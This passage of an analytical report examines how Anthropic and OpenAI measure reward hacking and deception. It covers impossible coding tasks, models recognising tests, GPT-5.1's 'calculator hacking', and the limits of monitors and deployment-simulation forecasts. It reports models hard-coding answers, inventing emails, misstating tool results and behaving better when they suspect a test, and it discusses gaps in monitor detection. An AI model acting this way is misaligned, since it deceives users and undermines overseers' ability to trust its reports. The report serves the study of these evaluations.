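| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | anti-hack | 12.5 | −7 to 32 | 1.2 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | none | 7.5 | −14 to 29 | 0.7 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | anti-hack | 17.5 | −2 to 37 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | anti-hack | 25 | 7 to 43 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.6, newer reading to older | anti-hack | 15 | −5 to 35 | 1.5 |

The difference between 45% and 37.5% is three runs out of 40, which could easily be due to chance. A gap of that size would need about 330 attempts per model to be statistically significant at the 5% level (z = 1.96). Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 a modest improvement on Opus 4.5, but that improvement could also be due to chance. The fall from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

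The last row compares Opus 4.6 with itself. It is a rough version of the null test from the first section, in which a team runs the whole comparison on an unchanged model. The two readings differ by 15 points, almost as much as the 17.5 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7's 12.5% is significantly below the newer Opus 4.6 reading of 37.5%, but not significantly below the older one (z = 1.2). The newer reading is the proper comparison if both models ran on the same harness, as the reports suggest, but if that reading was unusually high by chance, it would exaggerate the improvement in Opus 4.7.

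A paired comparison could be more precise, because Anthropic gives successive models the same problems. If the 40 attempts are 40 problems tried once each, the difference without the anti-hack prompt would be clearest if all 15 problems on which Mythos Preview hacked were among the 18 on which Opus 4.6 hacked. The z-score would still be only 1.8. With the prompt, the greatest possible overlap would raise the z-score from 1.8 to 2.9. Anthropic could settle this by publishing results for each problem. If the 40 attempts are repeated runs of a few problems, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table suggests.

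Small samples are better at detecting large effects, and the anti-hack prompt often has a large effect. It cut Opus 4's hacking rate from 85% to 30% and Opus 4.7's from 45% to 12.5%, both far larger drops than chance would explain, while Sonnet 3.7's rate stayed at 85%. The test is therefore good evidence of whether a model responds to an instruction not to cheat, but weak evidence of small changes between successive releases.

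### The computer-use version

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic extended the impossible-task tests to models that operate a computer through its graphical interface. It edited the environment to make the requested task impossible and planted an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as a hidden programming interface or login credentials. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the planted shortcuts, but it more often found its own way around the obstacle without asking. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a nonexistent code repository, it created the repository and the issue. Unlike earlier models, it did such things even when its instructions discouraged them.

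Anthropic used an updated version of the impossible coding tasks for Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking* reports that Mythos Preview hacked in 13.3% of attempts with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with a discouraging one, compared with 24.0% and 31.6% for Opus 4.6. These percentages would fit about 75 attempts per model with the neutral prompt and 79 with the discouraging one. If those counts are right, the gap between the models is within the range expected by chance with the neutral prompt (z = 1.7), but not with the discouraging one (z = 4.9). Opus 4.6's higher rate with the discouraging prompt could easily be noise, but there is no sign that the prompt reduced its hacking.

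These tasks have no failing unit test to identify a hack, so the grader has to judge what the user would have wanted. Inventing an email is clearly unacceptable. Some users might welcome the model using a page's underlying code when its buttons are broken, although in some runs Anthropic instructed the model to use only the graphical interface.

### High rates on unusual tasks

An impossible-task rate measures how often a model cheats when it cannot succeed honestly, not how often users will encounter cheating. In the notation of the first section, the test measures h(x), the chance of a hack, on inputs whose share of traffic w(x) may be tiny. For example, if one coding session in 1,000 were impossible, and the model hacked in 40% of those sessions and 1% of the others, impossible sessions would account for only about 4% of its hacks. Halving the rate on them would hardly change how often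 users encounter cheating.

Anthropic states in the Sonnet 4.5 card that its tests deliberately provoke hacking and do not reflect real-world rates. It had been less cautious about Opus 4.1, taking slight rises on some tests as a sign that the model might hack somewhat more in deployment than Opus 4, although the two models had the same average over all six measures.

Anthropic reports that, on average across its evaluations, Sonnet 4.5 hacks about half as often as the Claude 4 models. A simple mean of the five published rates gives roughly the same result. Sonnet 4.5's five rates sum to 77 percentage points, and 73 of those come from the two impossible-task rates, so its average depends almost entirely on the impossible tasks.

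The rate was very different in real use: when Anthropic monitored its own employees' use of Mythos Preview and earlier versions of it, it found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. These attempts were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when a bug or outage blocked the task, which are ordinary versions of an impossible task. The two rates do not contradict each other, because the coding test measured a different behavior and counted it differently. Both are consistent with a model that cheats readily when blocked but is seldom blocked.

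The tests also cover only some kinds of hack. Anthropic designed most of them to catch explicit cheating, such as hard-coded answers. By Sonnet 4.5, it found that other hacks were more common, including writing tests that check a stand-in for the program and working around a bug instead of fixing it. It had also noticed that the model was overconfident in its own code, but had no evaluation that could reliably measure how often this happened in deployment.

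Anthropic's live comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in January 2026 gave opposite results depending on which conversations were used. In conversations that users had rated or harm classifiers had flagged, Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much of the work it had completed more often than Opus 4.5. When both models answered older conversations in which another Claude model had done this, Opus 4.6 did it less often. Neither sample represents all traffic, and Anthropic warns that it had not fully validated the automated judgments.

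### Models that recognize a test

A programming task with an absurd expected answer may look like a trap, so evaluation awareness is a particular concern here. OpenAI measured how much its own tests differed from real use for GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5.1. A detector classified 100% of the runs from reward-hacking tests and 5.38% of production traffic as tests. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 76% of the test runs and 0.12% of production traffic.

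Some of this gap may come from the subject matter. Unlike a request for a recipe, a task that tempts a model to cheat gives it a reason to consider who will check the work. Real coding sessions with broken tests would be a fairer comparison. The detector's result also shows only that test runs can be told apart from traffic, and a model could miss differences that a detector picks up. Still, the figures leave little reason to assume that GPT-5.2 treated the tests as ordinary work.

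The problem can be written as a formula. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, h₁ its hacking rate in those runs, and h₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

r · h₁ + (1 − r) · h₀

If r is 9%, the model doesn't recognize the test in 91% of runs. A measured rate of 37.5% would then imply that h₀ is at most about 41%, which is its value if the model never hacked when it recognized the test. If r is 100%, h₀ drops out of the formula and the test provides no direct evidence about it.

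Anthropic's published rates of how often its models recognize that they are being tested come from a different kind of test, its behavioral audits, in which one model plays the users and tools in a scenario and another grades the response. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model recognized many of these scenarios as tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. Anthropic then made the scenarios more realistic by having a separate model reject messages that showed obvious signs of being artificial. This filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behavior by about 5%.

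Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that, even with the filter, 9% of the audit transcripts showed the model clearly voicing a suspicion that it was being tested. This was more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. Anthropic withheld the full results from another set of scenarios because it did not trust them to represent real behavior.

A newer model can also mention being tested less often while being better at recognizing tests. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, compares an early version of that model with Sonnet 4.5. Without written reasoning, the rate of mentioning being tested was 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.7% for Opus 4.5. With written reasoning, the rates were 36.3% and 17.1%. But when the testers asked the models to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 was two to three percentage points more accurate.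 How often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor guide to r, since it can recognize a test without saying so.

Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic found internal patterns in Sonnet 4.5 that represented being evaluated and grew stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model behaved worse, but its worst misalignment rates were still lower than those of its predecessors. This supports Anthropic's view that the improvement was partly real, at least in the scenarios it tried. The result is weaker evidence about the impossible coding tasks, where it is unclear whether suspecting a test makes a model hack more or less. A model may report the broken unit test if it suspects a test of honesty, but hack more if it suspects a benchmark that rewards only passing.

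### When a test enters training

A companion test in the same cards shows how training can make a measurement less informative. Anthropic selected difficult coding problems, of the kind it uses in training, on which earlier models had often hard-coded answers. Unlike the impossible tasks, these problems have honest solutions. On the version of this test introduced with Sonnet 4.5, the hacking rate measured by the classifier fell from 64% for Sonnet 3.7 to 16% for Opus 4, 1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On the simpler harness, the impossible-task rates for the same five models were 85%, 85%, 53%, 55% and 50%.

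Anthropic credits most of the reduction it had seen by Sonnet 4.5 to training environments and rewards that were harder to cheat, combined with close monitoring. The improvement is probably real for tasks like those in training. But a hacking rate of 0% on such tasks could mean that a model has stopped cheating in general or only on familiar problems. The impossible tasks, which Anthropic describes as outside the training distribution, show that a willingness to cheat remained. The two tests can also rank models in opposite orders. Haiku 3.5 hacked on 60% of the training-style problems and Sonnet 4.5 on 1%, yet Haiku 3.5 hacked less often on the impossible tasks.

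The impossible tasks could lose their value in the same way. If a developer rewards a model for reporting broken tests during training, the model may learn to report that kind of defect and still cheat when something else goes wrong. If the developer uses the test's own classifier as a training reward, the model may learn to avoid only what the classifier catches, a risk already noted for GPT-5's sycophancy score. In either case, the measured rate of cheating would fall more than the model's actual tendency to cheat.

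In May 2025 Anthropic published the anti-hack prompt and the broken integration task, with examples of good and bad responses, so models trained on later web pages could also be exposed to them. Even Opus 4.6 could have been trained on them, since its public web data runs to that month, but there's no evidence that this has affected any score.

Training a model to admit that a task is impossible is a sensible way to make it more honest, but the developer then needs to test it on tasks it has not practiced. The developer can write new impossible tasks with other kinds of defect and run them alongside the old ones. If the model hacks much more often on the new tasks, and earlier models hacked about equally often on both sets, it has probably learned behavior specific to the old tasks.

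Anthropic already uses a similar check on programs. It runs solutions to the training-style problems through hidden tests, which are altered versions of the tests the model could see. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones was probably fitted to the visible ones, although an ordinary bug can produce the same result. Opus 4 initially had a hidden-test rate of 13% and a classifier rate of 9%. After Anthropic changed the problem set and fixed bugs that had slightly inflated the hidden-test rate, the hidden-test rate was 6% and the classifier rate was 16%.

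### The case for keeping a fixed test

Despite these problems, a fixed test has advantages over live traffic. A developer can run it before release, repeat it on any older model that is still available, and give every model the same tasks. Live traffic may contain few impossible tasks, but a fixed test can concentrate on them, so 40 attempts are enough to detect a large change in behavior. Outside researchers can apply the same design to other developers' models, as they have with ImpossibleBench, a public benchmark of impossible coding tasks.

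These advantages depend on holding the rest of the procedure constant. When Anthropic changed the harness for Sonnet 4.5, it kept the same problems and reran the older models, so readers can see the break in the series and still compare models across it. A developer that also kept the old harness and classifier could test each new model with both the old and new versions and see how much of a change came from the procedure. With several hundred attempts per model, it could detect the five- or ten-point differences between recent releases. It would also need to keep some of the tasks private and out of training.

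## Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1: finding a reward hack nobody was tracking

Anthropic's impossible tasks measure a kind of cheating their designers anticipated. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.1 that reasons before it answers, reached ChatGPT's users with a hack that OpenAI was not tracking. The model did arithmetic in the browser and presented it as a search, a behavior called calculator hacking. OpenAI discussed the behavior in a research post that December, and it became the only known case on which OpenAI could test its search for unknown misbehavior.

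### The behavior and its probable cause

Suppose a user asks how much a 4% raise would add to a $58,000 salary. The model can answer with one multiplication, without looking anything up. A model that calculator hacks sends the multiplication to the browser, gets $2,320 back and presents the answer as something it looked up. The figure is right, but the user now trusts it in the mistaken belief that it came from a web page.

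The probable cause is a training error that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Williams and colleagues do not discuss the cause, but such a reward would explain what they found. If calling the browser raises the score whether or not the call finds anything, the easiest way to earn the reward is to send the browser something trivial, even though the designer wanted researched answers.

OpenAI has not stated in text how often GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) ranks it as the highest rate of misaligned behavior in a chart that also covers GPT-5.4. In 322 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 presented information as true while its reasoning indicated otherwise. If the ranking includes that figure, GPT-5.1 calculator hacked in more than 322 of every 100,000 responses. GPT-5.2, released that December,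 did so in 11.0 per 100,000, so the rate probably fell about 30-fold or more.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations," but the definition from Williams and colleagues requires the model to behave as though it had searched. A model that calculates openly, and so has no source to cite, might fit the name but not the definition. Williams and colleagues also slightly refined the categories from the December post, so rates from before and after that change may not be comparable.

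### The broad monitor that came before

For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI was already monitoring for deception in a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. The monitor read the model's chain of thought and flagged responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, the older reasoning model, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking.

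On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses (its sensitivity) and that 81% of its flags were correct (its precision). Precision depends on how common deception is in the data, and OpenAI does not say how common it was in this dataset, so the 81% may not hold for traffic. Without a precision figure for traffic, GPT-5's true rate could be anywhere from zero, if every flag was false, to 2.5%, if every flag was correct and the monitor missed 16% of deceptive responses. The difference between the models is much less uncertain. If the monitor was equally accurate on both, its specificity, the share of non-deceptive responses it leaves unflagged, was at least 97.9%, because it flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses. Dividing the 2.7-point gap in flag rates by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) then gives a real fall of 3.2 or 3.3 points.

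OpenAI then sorted the flagged responses by type. GPT-5 did better than o3 in every category except deciding not to cite sources when the system prompt required citations, which it did more often. In many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. This behavior resembles the later "Avoid Citations" category, which suggests a connection but does not show that one grew out of the other.

A monitor this broad can flag a new kind of deception that its instructions don't name. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2, reports deception rates of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2, measured with similar monitors on traffic from A/B tests before release. The rate for GPT-5.1 is much higher than GPT-5's 2.1%. Calculator hacking may account for some of the increase, but OpenAI gives only the total, which also includes invented tool results, made-up citations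 and overconfidence. OpenAI may also have changed the monitor's instructions between the two cards. If it added calculator hacking to them, part of the increase would come from the new label.

These totals also differ from the later measurements. Williams and colleagues' rates for GPT-5.2 in the eight categories closest to deception add up to about 954 per 100,000. Even if no response belongs to two categories, that is under 1% of responses, whereas the card reports 1.6% for the same model.

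### What the tests for known faults showed

The GPT-5.2 card also reports deception tests that OpenAI based on faults it had seen before. One removes the images from questions about charts and checks whether the model answers anyway. In another, every call to the browser returns an error, and a third sets impossible coding tasks.

| Deception rate, % | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
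| Production traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Prompts like those that had drawn deception before | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1 | 54 |
| Broken browser | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6 | 25.6 |

In production traffic, GPT-5.1 was deceptive nearly five times as often as GPT-5.2. On the tests built around particular faults, it looked better than GPT-5.2, except on the broken-browser test, where the two looked about the same. Some of GPT-5.2's high deception scores have a fairly innocent explanation. OpenAI found that strict output requirements, such as a single integer, pushed the model to answer without the image, and that on some coding tasks it tried in good faith to build a missing codebase. Still, anyone choosing between the two models by these tests would have picked GPT-5.1.

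The broken-browser test is the closest to calculator hacking, and it shows why a fixed list of tests can miss a similar fault. It checks whether a model invents results when the browser fails. In calculator hacking, the browser works and the result is genuine, but the model gives a false impression of how it got the result. The prompts that had previously elicited deception ranked the models correctly, but they also came from failures that OpenAI knew about.

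### How the audit searches

Before releasing a candidate model, Williams and colleagues generate its responses to recent real conversations. An automated auditor reads the responses and proposes kinds of misbehavior that may be new. Adjudicators compare each proposal with the existing categories, using a rubric fixed in advance. If a proposal passes, the team writes a grader prompt and freezes it. The grader then labels the sampled responses, and the rate of misbehavior it finds is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real traffic to test the forecast. Freezing the prompt prevents the team from rewording it until the forecast and the result agree.

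Whether the audit finds something "new" depends partly on the rubric. One of the 20 existing categories, lying about tools, covers misstated tool outputs and invented results attributed to a tool. An adjudicator who read that category broadly could have put calculator hacking in it, and the audit would have reported nothing new. In GPT-5.4's traffic, lying about tools occurred in 207 of every 100,000 responses, so another 35 would have looked like a modest rise in a known problem.

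Developers can use a list of tracked behaviors to compare the rate of each one across models, and an audit to find categories that the list lacks. OpenAI discussed calculator hacking as a finding in December 2025, and in March 2026 it appeared among the tracked behaviors in GPT-5.4's system card.

### The smallest rate the audit can detect

Williams and colleagues estimate that their audit could reliably detect a new behavior in GPT-5.4's traffic if it occurred at a rate of at least 2.86 per 100,000. This assumes that the audit always finds a new behavior that occurs at least 10 times in the sample.

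If a behavior has a true rate θ and the sample contains N responses, the expected number of cases is λ = Nθ. The actual number varies by chance. For rare, independent events it closely follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of fewer than 10 cases is

Pr(K < 10) = e^(−λ) · Σ λ^k / k!, summed over k = 0 to 9

If a behavior is expected to occur 10 times, 46% of samples would contain fewer than 10 cases, so a count below 10 would not rule out that rate. The probability of seeing fewer than 10 falls to 7% when 15 cases are expected and to 0.5% when 20 are.

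Williams and colleagues set the limit at 0.5% by splitting a 5% risk across up to 10 new behaviors. This keeps the total risk within 5% because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are related. Twenty expected cases in about 700,000 responses then give the threshold of one in 35,000.

The next table recalculates this threshold after changing one assumption at a time.

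| Change | Expected cases needed | Smallest detectable rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 2.86 |
| At most 1 new behavior | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| Up to 100 new behaviors | 23.7 | 3.39 |
| Audit needs 50 occurrences | 70.1 | 10.0 |
| Audit needs 100 occurrences | 127.6 | 18.2 |
| Sample of 200,000 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Raising the assumed number of new behaviors from 10 to 100 lifts the threshold by less than a fifth. The threshold depends much more on how many occurrences the audit needs, which is the number with the least evidence behind it.

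The threshold also applies only to the traffic in the sample. For GPT-5.4, the sample covered two weeks in March 2026 and excluded business accounts, programming sessions in Codex and conversations with file attachments. The audit could therefore miss a hack that occurred mostly when users uploaded spreadsheets, even if it was far more common than one in 35,000.

### How far to trust an empty result

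A useless audit would also have found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, because the rule counts only behaviors that the audit proposes and the adjudicators approve. That finding therefore depends on the assumption that the audit always catches a behavior once it has occurred 10 times.

Suppose the audit had a 20% chance of overlooking a behavior even after 10 occurrences. It would then miss a behavior at the threshold about 20% of the time instead of 0.5%, and a larger sample would help only if the extra cases made the behavior easier to spot. If the auditor instead recognized only one occurrence in five as odd and needed to recognize 10, the threshold would rise fivefold, to about 14 per 100,000, which is above GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking.

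The only evidence that the audit has good recall is calculator hacking itself, which it would have found in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. But calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1, occurring in more than 322 of every 100,000 responses, so a sample of 200,000 would contain over 640 cases. An auditor that notices a pattern with hundreds of examples may well miss one with ten.

OpenAI also knew about calculator hacking before it ran this audit, and even an honest team may more readily match a vague proposal to a behavior it already knows about. It is not very reassuring that the audit found the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in this traffic, because a behavior that everyone overlooked would not be counted as a miss.

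OpenAI could measure recall directly by giving the auditor samples with known numbers of instances of a hack, say 10, 30 and 100, after removing all mention of that hack from its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a related experiment on a different system, a monitor that rates misbehavior by OpenAI's internal coding agents from 0 to 4. OpenAI took examples from known categories, removed each example's category from the monitor's prompt, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still gave at least a 2 to 95% of the cases originally rated 3, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half of them.

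This result is encouraging for detection in general but less so for getting cases to a person, because OpenAI's reviewers mainly read those rated 3 or 4. OpenAI said it was developing further stages to pass on unusual cases with lower ratings. The result may also overstate the monitor's ability, since people had already recognized the removed categories as misbehavior. A strange new behavior such as calculator hacking, in which the answer is correct and nothing breaks, could be harder to spot.

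### The missed forecast for GPT-5.4

Once OpenAI was tracking calculator hacking, it could forecast the rate. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. They fixed this forecast after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the production results. The rate in production instead rose to 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, their largest error for that model. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

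Chance cannot explain the rise from 11.0 to 35.2 per 100,000 responses. If the rates come from about 200,000 and 700,000 responses, there were roughly 22 and 246 cases, and the z-score of the difference is about 7.5. Grader error is harder to rule out, because a drop of 0.024 percentage points in specificity would add enough false positives to produce the same increase. Specificity could drop even with a frozen prompt if the innocent responses changed. Users may also have asked for more calculations, or different ones, during the GPT-5.4 sample, which covered part of March, than during the GPT-5.2 sample, which ran from mid-December through January.

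A change in the conversations probably does not explain the whole 3.2-fold rise. Williams and colleagues estimate that in a perfectly realistic test environment, the largest error in any category from using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's would have been about 2.5-fold. However, this estimate depends on the same simulation that failed to reproduce most of the hacking.

They attribute the missed forecast mainly to that simulation. When they gave GPT-5.4 conversations from its own deployment, leaving the environment as the main difference, the model still behaved differently in simulation than in production. They suspect the cause was the software they used to generate responses, which differed from the production version. They have since corrected it. They do not identify the feature that suppressed calculator hacking. The browser is an obvious candidate, because the model can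 hack this way only if the browser is available and accepts calculations.

In GPT-5.4's system card, OpenAI had cited its pre-release estimates as further evidence that very significant increases in misaligned behavior were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking tripled, though it is hardly among the most concerning categories.

The same flaw would have weakened the search for new behaviors. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the simulation would have shown it at 1.7 per 100,000, below the audit's threshold of 2.86. A simulated sample of 700,000 responses would have contained about 12 cases, with a one-in-four chance of containing fewer than 10, and a sample of 200,000 would have contained three or four. The developer would then have had to find the hack in live traffic, after users had received it.

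## Replaying old conversations to predict GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates

OpenAI used a method called deployment simulation to make 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including the missed one for calculator hacking. The method replays real conversations from an older model's deployment, has the candidate model write the next response, and counts how often it misbehaves. Like a fixed test, the simulation can run before release, but its inputs come from ordinary users.

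### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues draw user messages uniformly at random from the older model's recent traffic. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix), discard the rest, and have the candidate model write the next response. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and then to check the train times. The prefix contains the first request, GPT-5.2's plan and the second request, and GPT-5.4 answers the second request.

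The team then uses the audit and the frozen graders from the previous section to forecast each behavior's rate before release and measure it afterward.

Williams and colleagues write the simulated rate as r(X → Y), where X is the model that responds and Y is the model whose traffic supplied the prefixes. They used r(5.4 → 5.2) as the forecast for GPT-5.4 and later compared it with r(5.4), the rate in GPT-5.4's own traffic.

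The simulation covers only one response per prefix, and the older model wrote the earlier replies. It could miss behavior that builds up over several of the new model's replies, or that appears only once users adapt to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

All the graders are copies of GPT-5 Thinking with different instructions. For deception and similar behavior, they read the model's chain of thought as well as its answer. Because the same graders label the simulated and the real responses, a good forecast shows that the team can predict what its graders will flag, but not that the flags are correct. Shared false flags can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the true rates are 10 per 100,000 responses in simulation and 40 in production, a fourfold error.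 If the grader catches every case but adds 100 false flags per 100,000 responses to each, the measured rates are 110 and 140, and the error appears to be under 1.3-fold.

### The traffic and the categories

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the versions that reason before answering. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information first. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, conversations with file attachments, and all conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex.

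Because of these exclusions, the forecasts provide little evidence about how often a model special-cases unit tests, a form of reward hacking. A model will mostly do this in coding sessions, many of which take place in Codex or through the API.

Eleven of the 20 tracked categories are disallowed content, such as harassment or sexual material. The other nine cover deception, reward hacking and a model's stated suspicion that it is being tested. Two are explicitly named as hacks: calculator hacking and "confirmation hacking," in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. Lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work are closely related to reward hacking, because the model may get credit for work it did not do.

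### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

OpenAI was already comparing models before release by measuring how often each new one failed on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, so the three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) give 27 chances to predict whether a rate would rise or fall.

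In 13 of the 27 changes, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. Without those three, the simulation was correct in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. In the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts were correct in nine and the simulation in eight.

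Some of the 13 large changes may not be real. The extremism rate fell 2.5-fold, from 2.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 0.8 for GPT-5.2, but in samples of 200,000 that is a drop from about four responses to two. Chance could easily have produced this drop, but it still counts as a correct prediction by the simulation.

None of the 13 changes involves reward hacking or deception, because the hard prompts do not cover those behaviors. When Williams and colleagues include every tracked category, the simulation's accuracy on large changes is 84%.

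Williams and colleagues predict whether a rate will rise or fall by comparing two simulated rates, one for each model. If the simulation is wrong by the same factor for both, the comparison still shows which rate is higher. But it can also mislead, as it did for sexual content. GPT-5.4's forecast was 92.1 per 100,000, above the 88.7 that OpenAI had measured in GPT-5.2's traffic but below GPT-5.2's simulated rate of 100.3. Williams and colleagues therefore counted it as a predicted fall, but the rate rose to 110.2.

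### Predicting the rate itself

To estimate how many users will encounter a behavior, a developer needs its rate as well as the direction of change. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for five of the categories closest to reward hacking. The last two columns show by what factor each of two estimates missed GPT-5.4's observed rate. One estimate is the simulation's forecast, and the other assumes that GPT-5.4 behaves like GPT-5.2.

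| Category | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.09 | 1.01 |

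The method's best result was its prediction of lying about tools. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a prediction of 65 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was more than 200.

For fabricated facts, the simulation was less accurate than assuming no change. It predicted that the rate would fall by half, but the rate rose by a fifth. Sampling noise cannot explain the miss, because the standard errors of the two rates are only about 8 and 7 per 100,000, based on samples of 200,000 and 700,000.

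Grading errors may have contributed to the gap between 127 and 322. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warns that removing identifying details from conversations may cause false positives in this category, and may affect GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differently. If the removal also affects real and simulated responses differently, part of the gap comes from grading errors rather than from how often GPT-5.4 makes things up.

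Across all the releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold for its predictions. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold both for predictions made by replaying old conversations and for simply assuming that the rates would not change.

The correlation between forecast and observed rates is also less impressive than it looks. It is 0.91 across 60 pairs of category and release, on a logarithmic scale, which measures differences as ratios. Some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that rates fabricated facts as common and extremism as rare will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

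The formal comparison used a score called the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. A lower score is better. For rare behaviors, with observed rate q, forecast f and the previous model's rate b, the simulation's score minus the score for assuming no change is approximately

q · ln(b / f) + f − b

per response. A negative result favors the simulation. Expressed per 100,000 responses, fabricated facts give

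322.3 · ln(267.7 / 127.2) + 127.2 − 267.7 ≈ +99

and lying about tools gives

206.8 · ln(65.0 / 198.2) + 198.2 − 65.0 ≈ −97

The method's best result and one of its worst therefore almost cancel out. Calculator hacking adds another 57 against the simulation, and the remaining 17 categories together add about 5. The total is slightly against the simulation (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that the simulation did better overall than assuming no change.

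This also does not show that the simulation is useless. The score gives most weight to common behaviors, because the same proportional error counts 100 times as much at 300 per 100,000 as at 3. A few categories therefore decided the result, and the test had little chance of detecting a moderate advantage. If Williams and colleagues had not tracked fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better total.

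They point out that the simulation does best when behavior changes most. In the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of about 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than the old rate was in eight. It was closer in only three of the other nine. A developer does not know before release which categories will change, so it has to use the forecasts for all 20, including those where the simulation will add error to a rate that barely moves.

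The simulation lost on three large changes: calculator hacking, emotional reliance and mental health. It predicted that all three rates would fall from GPT-5.2's levels, but they rose. Emotional reliance, for example, went from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, against a forecast of 10.6. These mistakes are serious for a release decision because decision makers would be reassured about a behavior that is about to become more common.

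The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a news report on the method, gives the 92% and 54% success rates for predicting the direction of change but omits the method's failure to beat the old rates.

### What OpenAI fixed in advance

Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, filing the predictions and planned tests with a public registry before looking at the outcome. Preregistration guards against researchers seeing the results and then choosing, even unintentionally, the analysis that makes their method look good. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

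They filed the first version of the registration on March 6, 2026, and state that this was before GPT-5.4's release. But the release was probably on March 5, since the system card has that date and the measurement window, which began seven days after release, opened on March 12. The one-day difference hardly matters, because the registration still preceded every conversation in the window.

After the measurement window had closed on March 26, the team made a more important change: it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. The team reports that none of its members looked at the production results until April 21. The amendment changed only the forecasts and kept the same categories, measurement window, score and tests. The new forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcome, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

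After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in its baselines. One was a programming error in the estimates from the hard prompts, and correcting it improved those estimates. The other was a copying error, which put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

The table shows how the comparisons changed. The counts are the categories in which the simulation had the better score.

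| Forecasts used | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
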